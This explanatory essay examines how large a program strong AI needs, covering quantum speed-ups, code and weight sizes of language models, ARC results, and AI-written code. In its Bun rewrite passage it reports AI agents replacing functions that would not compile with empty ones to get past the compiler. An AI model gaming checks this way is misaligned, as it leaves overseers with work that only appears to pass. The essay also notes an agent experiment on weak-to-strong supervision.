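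In 2009 Yudkowsky and Aaronson discussed the same speed-up. Yudkowsky said that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could look twice as many moves ahead if it ran on a quantum computer. If there are b possible moves at each turn, looking d moves ahead means examining b^d positions, and with the square-root speed-up a quantum computer can search b^(2d) positions in b^d steps. He also calculated that if quantum hardware improved as fast as classical hardware, a doubling time of 18 months would in effect become 9, because doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of possibilities a machine can search. Aaronson described the switch to quantum computers as a one-time change that puts you on a slightly faster path. Neither of them knew of a way to use a quantum computer for the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind.

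They assumed that a quantum computer takes its steps as fast as a classical one. But real qubits make errors, so engineers spread the information in one reliable logical qubit over many physical qubits and check them continually, which makes every operation much slower. Suppose a future quantum computer performs a million reliable operations a second and a classical supercomputer performs 10¹⁸. The classical machine is 10¹² times as fast, so the quantum machine catches up only when √N reaches about 10¹², or N about 10²⁴. If each test takes 1,000 operations, both machines need about 32 years for a search of that size. The classical machine finishes any smaller search first, and if each test takes more operations, the quantum machine needs even longer to catch up. Engineers could improve these numbers a good deal, but researchers at Google reached a similar conclusion in 2021 and recommended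 looking for algorithms with more than a quadratic advantage.

### Quantum machine learning

When Google announced its Willow chip in December 2024, Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's Quantum AI laboratory, wrote that advanced AI would benefit significantly from quantum computing. He thought quantum computers would be indispensable for collecting some kinds of training data, training certain kinds of model and modelling systems in which quantum effects matter. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, goes further and claims that quantum technology will "fundamentally reshape AI", according to SlashGear's *NYC's First Quantum Computer Is Officially Online*. Neither statement implies that strong AI requires quantum computers, and both come from people whose business is building them.

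Much of the hope goes back to an algorithm for systems of linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. Machine learning constantly involves problems of the form

A x = b,

where A is a table of known numbers, b is a list of N known numbers and x is the list to find. A classical computer needs at least N steps just to write x down. The quantum algorithm stores x in the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits, so a list of a billion numbers fits in thirty. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of N, which would be an exponential improvement.

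The improvement depends on several conditions. The computer has to load the numbers in b into the qubits quickly, although just reading a billion numbers from an ordinary disk takes a billion steps. Each row of A should have few nonzero entries, or A must have some other convenient form. The equations must not be too sensitive to small errors, since the running time grows with the square of that sensitivity. Finally, a measurement gives only one position in the list x, with a probability that depends on the number there, so recovering all N numbers would take at least about N runs. The algorithm is useful to someone who wants only a summary of x, such as whether it resembles another list.

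In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash found an application that seemed to avoid these difficulties. An online shop has a huge, mostly blank table of customers and products, and wants to recommend products that a customer will like. A few types of taste explain most of the table. Their quantum algorithm could produce a good recommendation in a time that depended on the number of types and only the logarithm of the table's size, which was exponentially faster than any classical method then known.

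Aaronson suggested that Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, prove that no classical algorithm could match it. In 2018 she found one that did. The quantum algorithm assumed that the shop kept its data in a form that could be loaded quickly into qubits. Tang noticed that the same form lets a classical computer pick entries at random, favoring large ones. If a few types of taste explain the table, a small sample of rows and columns chosen this way is enough to make a recommendation. Her algorithm was slower than the quantum one only by a fixed power, whereas earlier classical algorithms were exponentially slower. She and others soon found classical counterparts for several more quantum learning algorithms, including those for grouping similar items and finding the main patterns in a table. The algorithm of Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd kept its advantage for tables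 that a small number of patterns cannot summarize.

Some researchers train quantum circuits by adjusting their settings like the weights of a neural network. But Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that in many such circuits, if training starts from random settings, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, leaving almost no signal for how to adjust the settings. Designers can avoid this by restricting the circuit, but the restrictions often also make the circuit easy to simulate on a classical computer.

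Aaronson has not changed his mind much since 2009. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he writes that the two biggest uses of quantum computers are still simulating quantum physics and breaking existing public-key encryption, both known since the 1990s. He considers the known speed-ups for optimization and machine learning "either modest or specialized or speculative".

### A proved advantage in learning

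The strongest case against Aaronson's assessment is a theorem about ordinary data. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) considers a machine that processes samples one at a time as they arrive, without storing them all. The machine must sort items into classes or reduce data with many measurements to a few informative ones. The paper proves that a small quantum computer can do this, while a classical machine must be exponentially larger to predict equally well.

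The method avoids two of the difficulties with linear equations. Each random sample makes a small change to the quantum state, so the complete data set doesn't have to be loaded first, and the machine produces a compact classical model instead of a state that is hard to read. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard, and it holds even if the classical machine has unlimited time.

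This is a real advantage in the size of the machine, but companies that train language models can afford a lot of memory. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text, which fit on a few large hard disks. The theorem could matter a great deal for data too plentiful to store, such as the output of a large physics experiment. It doesn't show that a quantum computer would train a language model faster, and it has no bearing on what kind of learning program strong AI requires.

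Other papers claim advantages closer to present hardware. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) concerns models that generate new data, and *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) concerns machines with only a few dozen qubits and no full protection against errors. The relevance of any such result to strong AI depends mainly on whether the data resemble what people learn from. Researchers can construct data that a quantum computer can learn easily but a classical one can't, for instance by hiding a pattern that only a quantum algorithm can find quickly. Nobody has shown that language or images contain such patterns, and classical networks have learned both rather well.

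### The machines built so far

Quantum hardware has improved quickly. QuEra (2025), a company that uses single atoms as qubits, reported that its university partners had kept an array of 3,000 qubits running for over two hours. In a separate experiment, a team led by Harvard ran algorithms with up to 96 logical qubits. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes and that they said was beyond the practical reach of leading classical methods. It included 2,415 operations on pairs of logical qubits and 468 T gates, which are especially resource-intensive to protect from errors. The calculation sampled from a random-looking distribution, a task chosen because it is hard for classical computers.

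In October 2026 Quantinuum reported a record for storing quantum information. Its 98-qubit Helios machine had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, while Google's Willow had about 772 in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. Computing with a qubit is harder than storing it. A simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). Each logical qubit in the record used up to 37 physical qubits, so Helios has room for only two of that quality. Thomas Wong, a physicist at Creighton University, estimated that known useful applications need around 100 logical qubits. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion. The company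 plans a fully fault-tolerant computer for 2029 (Quantinuum, 2026).

The United States Department of Energy aims for 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by late 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). That is more than two hundred times as many hard operations as IBM had managed, but still very few for a search. Finding one 40-bit program with Grover's algorithm takes about 820,000 rounds. If the test in each round needed 1,000 hard operations, the search would need about 8,000 times the department's target. A classical computer that tested a billion programs a second would try all 40-bit programs in about 18 minutes.

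In 2009, Yudkowsky and Aaronson thought that useful quantum computers might well arrive long before human-level AI. So far AI has moved faster. In his remarks about 2050, Aaronson wrote that AI had already gone beyond what many science-fiction writers imagined, while building a fault-tolerant quantum computer was still a "staggeringly hard" engineering problem that might take a few years, or a decade or more.

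Live Science's *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer* (May 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the company Multiverse Computing used a quantum processor to improve a large language model. They left the weights of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 unchanged, inserted small quantum circuits with about 6,000 adjustable numbers, and ran the combined system with a 156-qubit IBM processor. Infobae's *Una IA más inteligente y eficiente es posible con este modelo* (2026) reports that the model's perplexity fell by 1.4 percent. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so this drop would take it from, say, 10 to 9.86. The improved model also correctly answered some questions that the original got wrong, such as which planets have rings.

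Borja Aizpurua, the study's first author, said the team trained the circuits on a classical computer and only then ran them on quantum hardware, according to 24tv.ua's *Новую модель ИИ обучили с помощью квантового компьютера* ("New AI model trained using a quantum computer"). The headline therefore overstates the quantum computer's role. A classical computer that can train such circuits can also simulate them, at least at that size. The experiment shows that a language model can work with a quantum processor attached, but not that the processor gives it anything ordinary hardware couldn't.

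No developer of a leading AI system has reported using a quantum computer to train it or to run it for customers. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the best-known quantum computing companies had combined revenue of $188.8 million, of which more than $83 million came from a chip foundry that one of them owns. Nvidia's data-centre business, which sells the processors that train most AI, took in $107.6 billion in one quarter, according to Live Trading News' *Quantum Computing's Quarter* (2026). Some of those processors are now also used to help correct errors in quantum computers. In a calculation that Quantinuum announced in December 2026, Nvidia chips identified errors in its Helios quantum computer quickly enough to correct them while the calculation was still running.

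## How large today's AI systems are

The leading AI systems of 2026 run on ordinary computers, and enough of their parts are public to compare them with the estimates by Kurzweil, Carmack and others. A language model consists of the code people wrote for it, the general software that runs this code, and the weights. The weights can take up millions of times as much space as the code.

### A language model in 200 lines

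Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spent years trying to write the shortest program that trains a GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. His *nanoGPT* has two main files, one with 330 lines for the network and one with 336 for the training loop, according to *REPO · NANOGPT*, a set of notes on the code. On a machine with eight GPUs, the program reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in about four days.

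GPT-2 only continues a text. Karpathy's *nanochat* also includes code for the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, for testing it, and for a web page where people can talk to it. Willison (*nanochat*, 2025) puts the program at around 8,000 lines, and *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* gives 8,300 lines in 44 files, or 334 kilobytes. That is 40 bytes a line, so Kurzweil's figure of 25 is a little low for this kind of code. Running it for four hours on a rented machine costs about $100 and produces a chatbot that can hold a simple conversation.

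In February 2026 Karpathy published a version in a single file of plain Python that uses no AI libraries. He had got it down to 243 lines, and then, as *The Illustrated MicroGPT* reports, found a simpler way to compute the gradients and reached 200. The program learns from a list of 32,033 first names and then invents new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". In *microgpt*, Karpathy explains what the lines do:

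1. The first few read the names and give each letter a number. A 27th number marks the beginning and end of a name.
2. Some forty lines carry out backpropagation, for which every number in the calculation keeps a record of the numbers it came from and of how much it would change if they did.
3. A short block creates the weights, 4,192 of them, and sets them at random.
4. The network itself takes another forty lines or so. It turns a letter and its position into a list of 16 numbers, and mixes in information from earlier letters in the name, giving more weight to the relevant ones (this step is called attention). After some further arithmetic it produces a probability for each possible next letter.
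5. The training loop takes a name, has the network predict each letter from those before it, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this 1,000 times, which takes about a minute on a laptop.
6. The last lines generate new names one letter at a time.

The network's uncertainty at the start is equivalent to a choice among 27 equally likely letters, and by the end it falls to the equivalent of a choice among about 11.

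The same design works at any size. If the network has L layers and represents each letter or word by d numbers, the number of weights is

12 × L × d² + the tables for tokens and positions.

Karpathy's program has L = 1 and d = 16, which gives 3,072 weights plus 1,120 in the tables. The largest GPT-2 has L = 48 and d = 1,600, which gives about 1.56 billion weights in all. GPT-3 has L = 96 and d = 12,288, which gives 175 billion, about 40 million times as many as Karpathy's program. Scaling his program up to the size of GPT-3 means changing a few settings and adding hardly any code, although plain Python would never finish training the larger model.

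Karpathy calls everything beyond his 200 lines "just efficiency". That fairly describes the code that makes the arithmetic fast, but not two items on his list of what production models add. One is filtering and mixing trillions of tokens of text. The other is training the model further, after the first round, on selected conversations and on tasks where a person or a program scores its answers. Somebody has to devise those tasks and the scoring, which correspond to the training signals that Byrnes left out of his count. The leading companies don't publish the code for this work, so outsiders can't say how long it is, but it could easily be longer than all the other code they write for a model.

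### The software underneath

Telmo Menezes objected to Carmack's low count, arguing that a few lines of Python depend on decades of other people's work. PyTorch, the library that does the mathematics for nanoGPT and nanochat, has very roughly two million lines. Training on thousands of GPUs requires more code to divide the work among them, and Nvidia's library for this, Megatron-LM, has on the order of 100,000 lines. Menezes also asked about the Linux kernel, which passed 40 million lines in 2025, mostly drivers for devices unrelated to AI.

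An agent program lets a language model act by passing its commands to a computer and returning the results. These programs vary widely in length. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, which was about half a million lines long. Yet the core of mini-SWE-agent, by the researchers who made SWE-bench, a well-known test of bug fixing, is about 100 lines of Python. With a good 2025 model, it fixed roughly 65 percent of the 500 bugs in the main version of that test. The test has flaws, but such a short program could not have done this well if most of the ability were in the agent's code. Much of a commercial agent's code handles menus, permissions, and support for different machines.

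### How much the weights hold

At two bytes per weight, the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, takes up 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a published size in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), has 1.6 trillion weights and takes up 3.2 terabytes. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their models secret. Li, of the company Pine AI, estimated them from how many obscure facts each model can recall. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion weights, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

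Sixteen bits of storage don't necessarily hold sixteen bits of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much they do hold by training small GPTs on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possible ones. A token therefore carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a string 704. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them only by storing them. The amount stored is

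the bits in the strings − the bits still needed to write them down with the network's help.

For example, if a network gives each correct next token a probability of one half, writing down a 64-token string takes only 64 more bits, and the network stores the other 640.

As Morris and colleagues trained networks on more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off, at 25 million bits for a network of 6.86 million weights. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight across all sizes. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Training may not find the best setting of the weights, so the true capacity could be higher.

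Other experiments give lower figures. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit with 100 repetitions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 bits for a network that had to memorize random labels. Depending on the figure used, DeepSeek V4 Pro could hold from 156 to 720 gigabytes. Both ends of that range are extrapolations, since the largest networks that Morris and colleagues filled with random strings had 20 million weights, 80,000 times fewer than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

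The table uses 3.6 bits per weight, and 25 bytes a line where no measured size is available.

| What is counted | Lines or weights | Size in storage | Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt, code | 200 lines | 5 KB | |
| nanoGPT, two main files | 666 lines | 17 KB | |
| nanochat, code | 8,300 lines | 334 KB | |
| *Chollet's estimate* | *10,000 lines* | *250 KB* | |
| Megatron-LM | about 100,000 lines | 2.5 MB | |
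| Claude Code | about 500,000 lines | 13 MB | |
| *Kurzweil's estimate* | *1 million lines* | *25 MB* | |
| PyTorch | about 2 million lines | 50 MB | |
| *Genome, Kurzweil's compressed figure* | | *50 MB* | |
| *Genome, losslessly compressed* | | *561 MB* | |
| microgpt, weights | 4,192 weights | 8 KB | 2 KB |
| nanochat, weights | 561 million weights | 1.1 GB | 250 MB |
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 3.6 GB |
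| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion weights | 3.2 TB | 720 GB |

The code written specifically for a model is about as short as Chollet and Carmack expected, excluding the unpublished training tasks. With PyTorch included, the total is of the same order of magnitude as Kurzweil's million lines. The weights are much larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro's take up 720 gigabytes, more than 14,000 times Kurzweil's figure for the compressed human genome.

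A trained model is more like an educated adult than a newborn, though, and the genome specifies only the newborn. Estimates of how much a person learns in a lifetime range from Landauer's 125 megabytes to 460 terabytes, which is wide enough to include almost any large model.

### Are the weights part of the program?

If the program is whatever determines the behaviour, it includes the weights. When the 4,192 trained numbers in Karpathy's program are replaced with random ones, it prints random letters, even though its code is unchanged. Description length also includes the weights.

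Counted this way, today's systems are huge programs, and Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits was thousands of times too low for a machine built like them. At 25 bytes a line, 720 gigabytes correspond to 29 billion lines. By Boehm's formula for programming labour, writing them would take an absurd 14 million person-years, or 14,000 years for a thousand programmers. Aaronson wavered between 10³ and 10⁴ years in 2009, so his guess would have been about right if people had to write the weights by hand, but training sets them in months.

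The case for leaving the weights out of the count is that nobody writes or reads them. A programmer can find and correct the line of code that rounds a price, but no single weight determines a model's output about Portugal. Without the weights, the program is small enough for one person to write, and Carmack was right about its length. But counting only the code is no better a guide to the work involved than counting the weights too, because it leaves out the text, the computing and the failed experiments.

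Karpathy proposed a different comparison in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. The weights are like the compiled file that a computer runs, and the source code is the training data together with the design of the network. This fits engineering practice, since engineers change a model's behaviour mostly by changing its data. It also makes the source code enormous, since Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. But people wrote nearly all of that text for other reasons, so AI developers don't have to write most of this "source code" themselves.

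Either way of counting is legitimate as long as the estimate of labour uses the same one. Dividing the size of the whole system by a programmer's writing speed is a mistake, and roughly the one Turing made before he turned to the child machine.

### The bitter lesson

Karpathy's 200 lines contain no grammar and no facts about names. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that programs like this keep outperforming those with built-in knowledge. Over 70 years, he wrote, researchers had repeatedly built what they knew about a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a general method that used more computing power overtook them. Sutton thought two kinds of method, search and learning, could keep improving with more computing power.

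His examples begin with chess, where a program using deep search beat Kasparov in 1997 while many researchers were still trying to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers gave up hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes once networks could learn better ones.

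Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and concluded that people should build only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that human ingenuity still mattered. Vision networks succeeded partly because their designers had built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. The chess example also supports Sutton less well than he suggested, since the machine that beat Kasparov evaluated positions using thousands of features that its builders had chosen with the help of grandmasters. Brooks's objection is a good one against the idea that computing power alone is responsible for progress, but such assumptions take up little code, so the objection hardly affects the estimate of length.

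Sutton himself has doubts about language models as an example of the lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that they get their knowledge from people, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The lesson would then still apply, but language models would be an example of the methods that get overtaken.

### Facts take up room, reasoning takes up less

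If strong AI is a small core with a large store of content, developers should be able to shrink the core without losing the ability to reason, but not the content without losing facts. Li compared how the two have changed over time. His 1,400 questions have answers that a model can't work out, such as the year a minor museum opened. A model that can narrow the year to the last five centuries still has to store about 9 bits.

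Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million weights to 1.6 trillion, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li found that newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers had estimated that the number of weights needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months, which would have raised scores by about 1.3 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends much more on reasoning, scores at a fixed size did rise, by about two points a month.

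These results are uncertain, partly because a language model graded the answers and because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has only 236 billion weights, far below the estimates for earlier versions, and he attributes this to its frequent refusals. Builders may also have tuned newer models to tests like GPQA Diamond, which would make reasoning look more compressible than it is.

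The difference between the two trends is too large for most of these problems to erase, and it supports the idea of a small core with a large store of knowledge. The minimum size of strong AI therefore can't be inferred from the trillions of weights in today's largest models, since a machine, like a person, can look up facts it doesn't already know.

### Small and large networks on ARC

Chollet's ARC puzzles are a harder test for the small-core view, because knowing facts helps little in solving them. Each puzzle gives example pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of only 7 million weights, to solve these puzzles. It solved 45 percent of the original set and 8 percent of the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, which was better than large models such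 as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The work won first prize for papers in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The network makes up for its small size by reusing its layers. It holds the puzzle, its current answer and its scratch work as lists of numbers. The same two layers revise the scratch work six times and then the answer once. The program runs this cycle three times and repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times, so it can use the same layers up to 336 times on one puzzle. Its training and solving procedures fit in about thirty lines of pseudocode. A version with 5 million weights solved 87 percent of very hard sudokus after training on 1,000 examples. Doubling the number of layers reduced this to under 80 percent, probably because the larger network memorized too much.

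In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a public copy of the network and found it less general than its scores suggest. It solved 40 percent of the original puzzles by trying 1,000 altered versions of each, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and taking a vote among the answers, but 29 percent with a single try. It reached most of its accuracy after the first round of revision. The network also receives an identification number for each puzzle, which points to a list of learned numbers. When the researchers replaced the identification number with a blank or a random one, the network solved no puzzles.

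They suggest that the list attached to each puzzle may work as a small stored program, which the shared network carries out. If so, the 7 million weights are an interpreter and the solutions are in the lists, much like a small version of Chollet's own design. The network can only do puzzles, and it can't solve a new one until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples. It shows that one kind of abstract reasoning needs few weights, but not how many a machine would need to do everything else as well.

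Large models have since overtaken it by a wide margin. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on the original puzzles. In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and loses points for using more moves than people need. People can solve every game. The best large model at the time of release scored 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's paper.

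Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. The foundation verified both results. For the September result, Astra ran on the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The weights were the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference came from the supporting software. Measuring an AI system's size by its weights alone leaves out that software.

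These results favour the large models over the tiny one, but they don't show that size is the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed how many weights their models have or how they trained them. A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months is also much too fast for bigger networks alone to explain.

### What the experts doubted, and what is still missing

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence.

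Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came eighteen months later. A respondent who expected neural networks to stay poor at unfamiliar problems was wrong. One who meant only that bigger networks would not be enough has a better case, because companies have also added training on tasks with scored answers, more computation per question, and software such as the harness. Whether those additions count as "current approaches" depends partly on how the term is defined. Companies had already begun using all of them when the survey appeared, and none replaced the basic design in Karpathy's file. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and no system is strong AI by the definition used since the beginning.

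The most obvious ability today's AI systems lack is learning on the job. A released model's weights stay fixed while people use it. It can keep notes and read them later, which helps a great deal, but it doesn't get better at a trade through a year of practice as an apprentice does. Carmack pointed out this gap in 2022. No developer has shown a system that can do a job lasting many months without people checking and redirecting it.

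Models also still state falsehoods confidently. Between 37 and 47 percent of answers to Li's questions about founding years were wrong, in cases where a person would usually say they didn't know. Even the best models answered only about a quarter of the most obscure questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

AI systems are further behind at physical work. No AI system, whatever robot it controls, can walk into an unfamiliar house, find the leak under the sink and repair it. A machine that could do a physicist's job would still have to learn a plumber's, and nobody yet knows whether that requires more code, more weights or only more data of a kind that the internet doesn't contain.

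## What AI-written code does to the engineering estimate

Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years and Boehm's cost formula both assume that people write the code, at a fairly steady rate. Since early 2025, AI agents have written much of the code at some companies. A program's length is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but someone still has to work out what the program should do.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

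Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors Bun kept having. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

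Bun's original code had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tested them on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and most of the remaining time went into fixing those and getting Bun's tests to pass. Sumner changed the instructions whenever the process went wrong, such as when copies of Claude undid one another's work or replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. After eleven days the Rust version passed every test. Users and developers later found 19 new faults, all since fixed.

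For a program of this length, Boehm's formula gives about 150 to 560 person-years. Sumner guessed that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to translate it by hand, or 750 working days in total. He supervised the AI for eleven days, which is about 70 times less labour than his guess and more than 3,000 times less than the formula's lowest figure. But AI doesn't account for the roughly fiftyfold gap between that figure and his guess. The formula includes design work, and Bun's design already existed.

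The saving in money was also much smaller than the saving in time. Sumner estimates that the computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Three engineers working for a year would have cost $600,000, at $200,000 each.

Translating a program is easier than writing a new one because the old code settles what the new code should do. Bun also had a test suite that makes more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. The agents could fix one failing test after another, just as searching for a program becomes easy when each piece has its own test. Most of the 19 faults came from lines that look alike in Zig and Rust but behave differently. Nobody has an earlier version of strong AI to translate, or a comparable test suite to show which parts of a new program work.

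### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 of its research staff how their output with its best model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

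Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Companies count such shares in different ways, and outsiders can't check them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that work on AI. By the end of the study, 17 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) showed such traces. The real share is probably higher, because programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

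The lowest engineering estimate for a million lines was 280 person-years. That would fall to 35 if programmers really were eight times as productive, to 140 if they were twice as productive, and to about 215 if they were 30 percent more productive. Studies of what happens to code after it is written support the smaller gains.

### From code to finished software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose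 use of AI hadn't changed.

Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company came close to its target in April 2026, the tenth month. After strict adjustment for other changes at the company each month, the gain was about 1.5 times. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The gains were mostly in newer repositories, with hardly any in the old ones. The researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an average, because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. They also caution that the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily.

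The number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, so the lighter review had done no visible harm by the end of the study. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, in the repositories it examined, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI, but less than 30 percent of those from the contributors with the most signs of automation.

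In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of AI use and the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to compare developers who took up an AI tool with similar ones who hadn't. Commits (saved changes to the code) rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line as the programmer types, by 140 percent once developers also had agents they could direct step by step, and by 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases (versions given to users) by 30 percent. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, and total app use didn't grow.

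Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the usual formula, with equal weight on each, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × a⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where a is AI effort and h is human effort. If both start at 1 and AI effort rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent, because people would still have to do their part at the old speed. Equal weights are only an illustration, and the elasticity itself could change as agents take over testing, design and the decision about what to build.

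### Can agents do the research?

Aaronson based his timetable of thousands of years on the difficulty of discovering what to write, so AI shortens that timetable only if it speeds up research.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, work done without AI, to AL5, work AI does entirely alone. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal messages and documents that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that none of the work had reached AL5. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for making such estimates and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's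 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index measures Claude's share of the work, which can rise without research speeding up by the same amount. AI makes some jobs easy enough to do that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error in Anthropic's systems. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. Such work raises Claude's share even if the most important research goes no faster than before.

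Agents do best when a program can score the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents tried to improve how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

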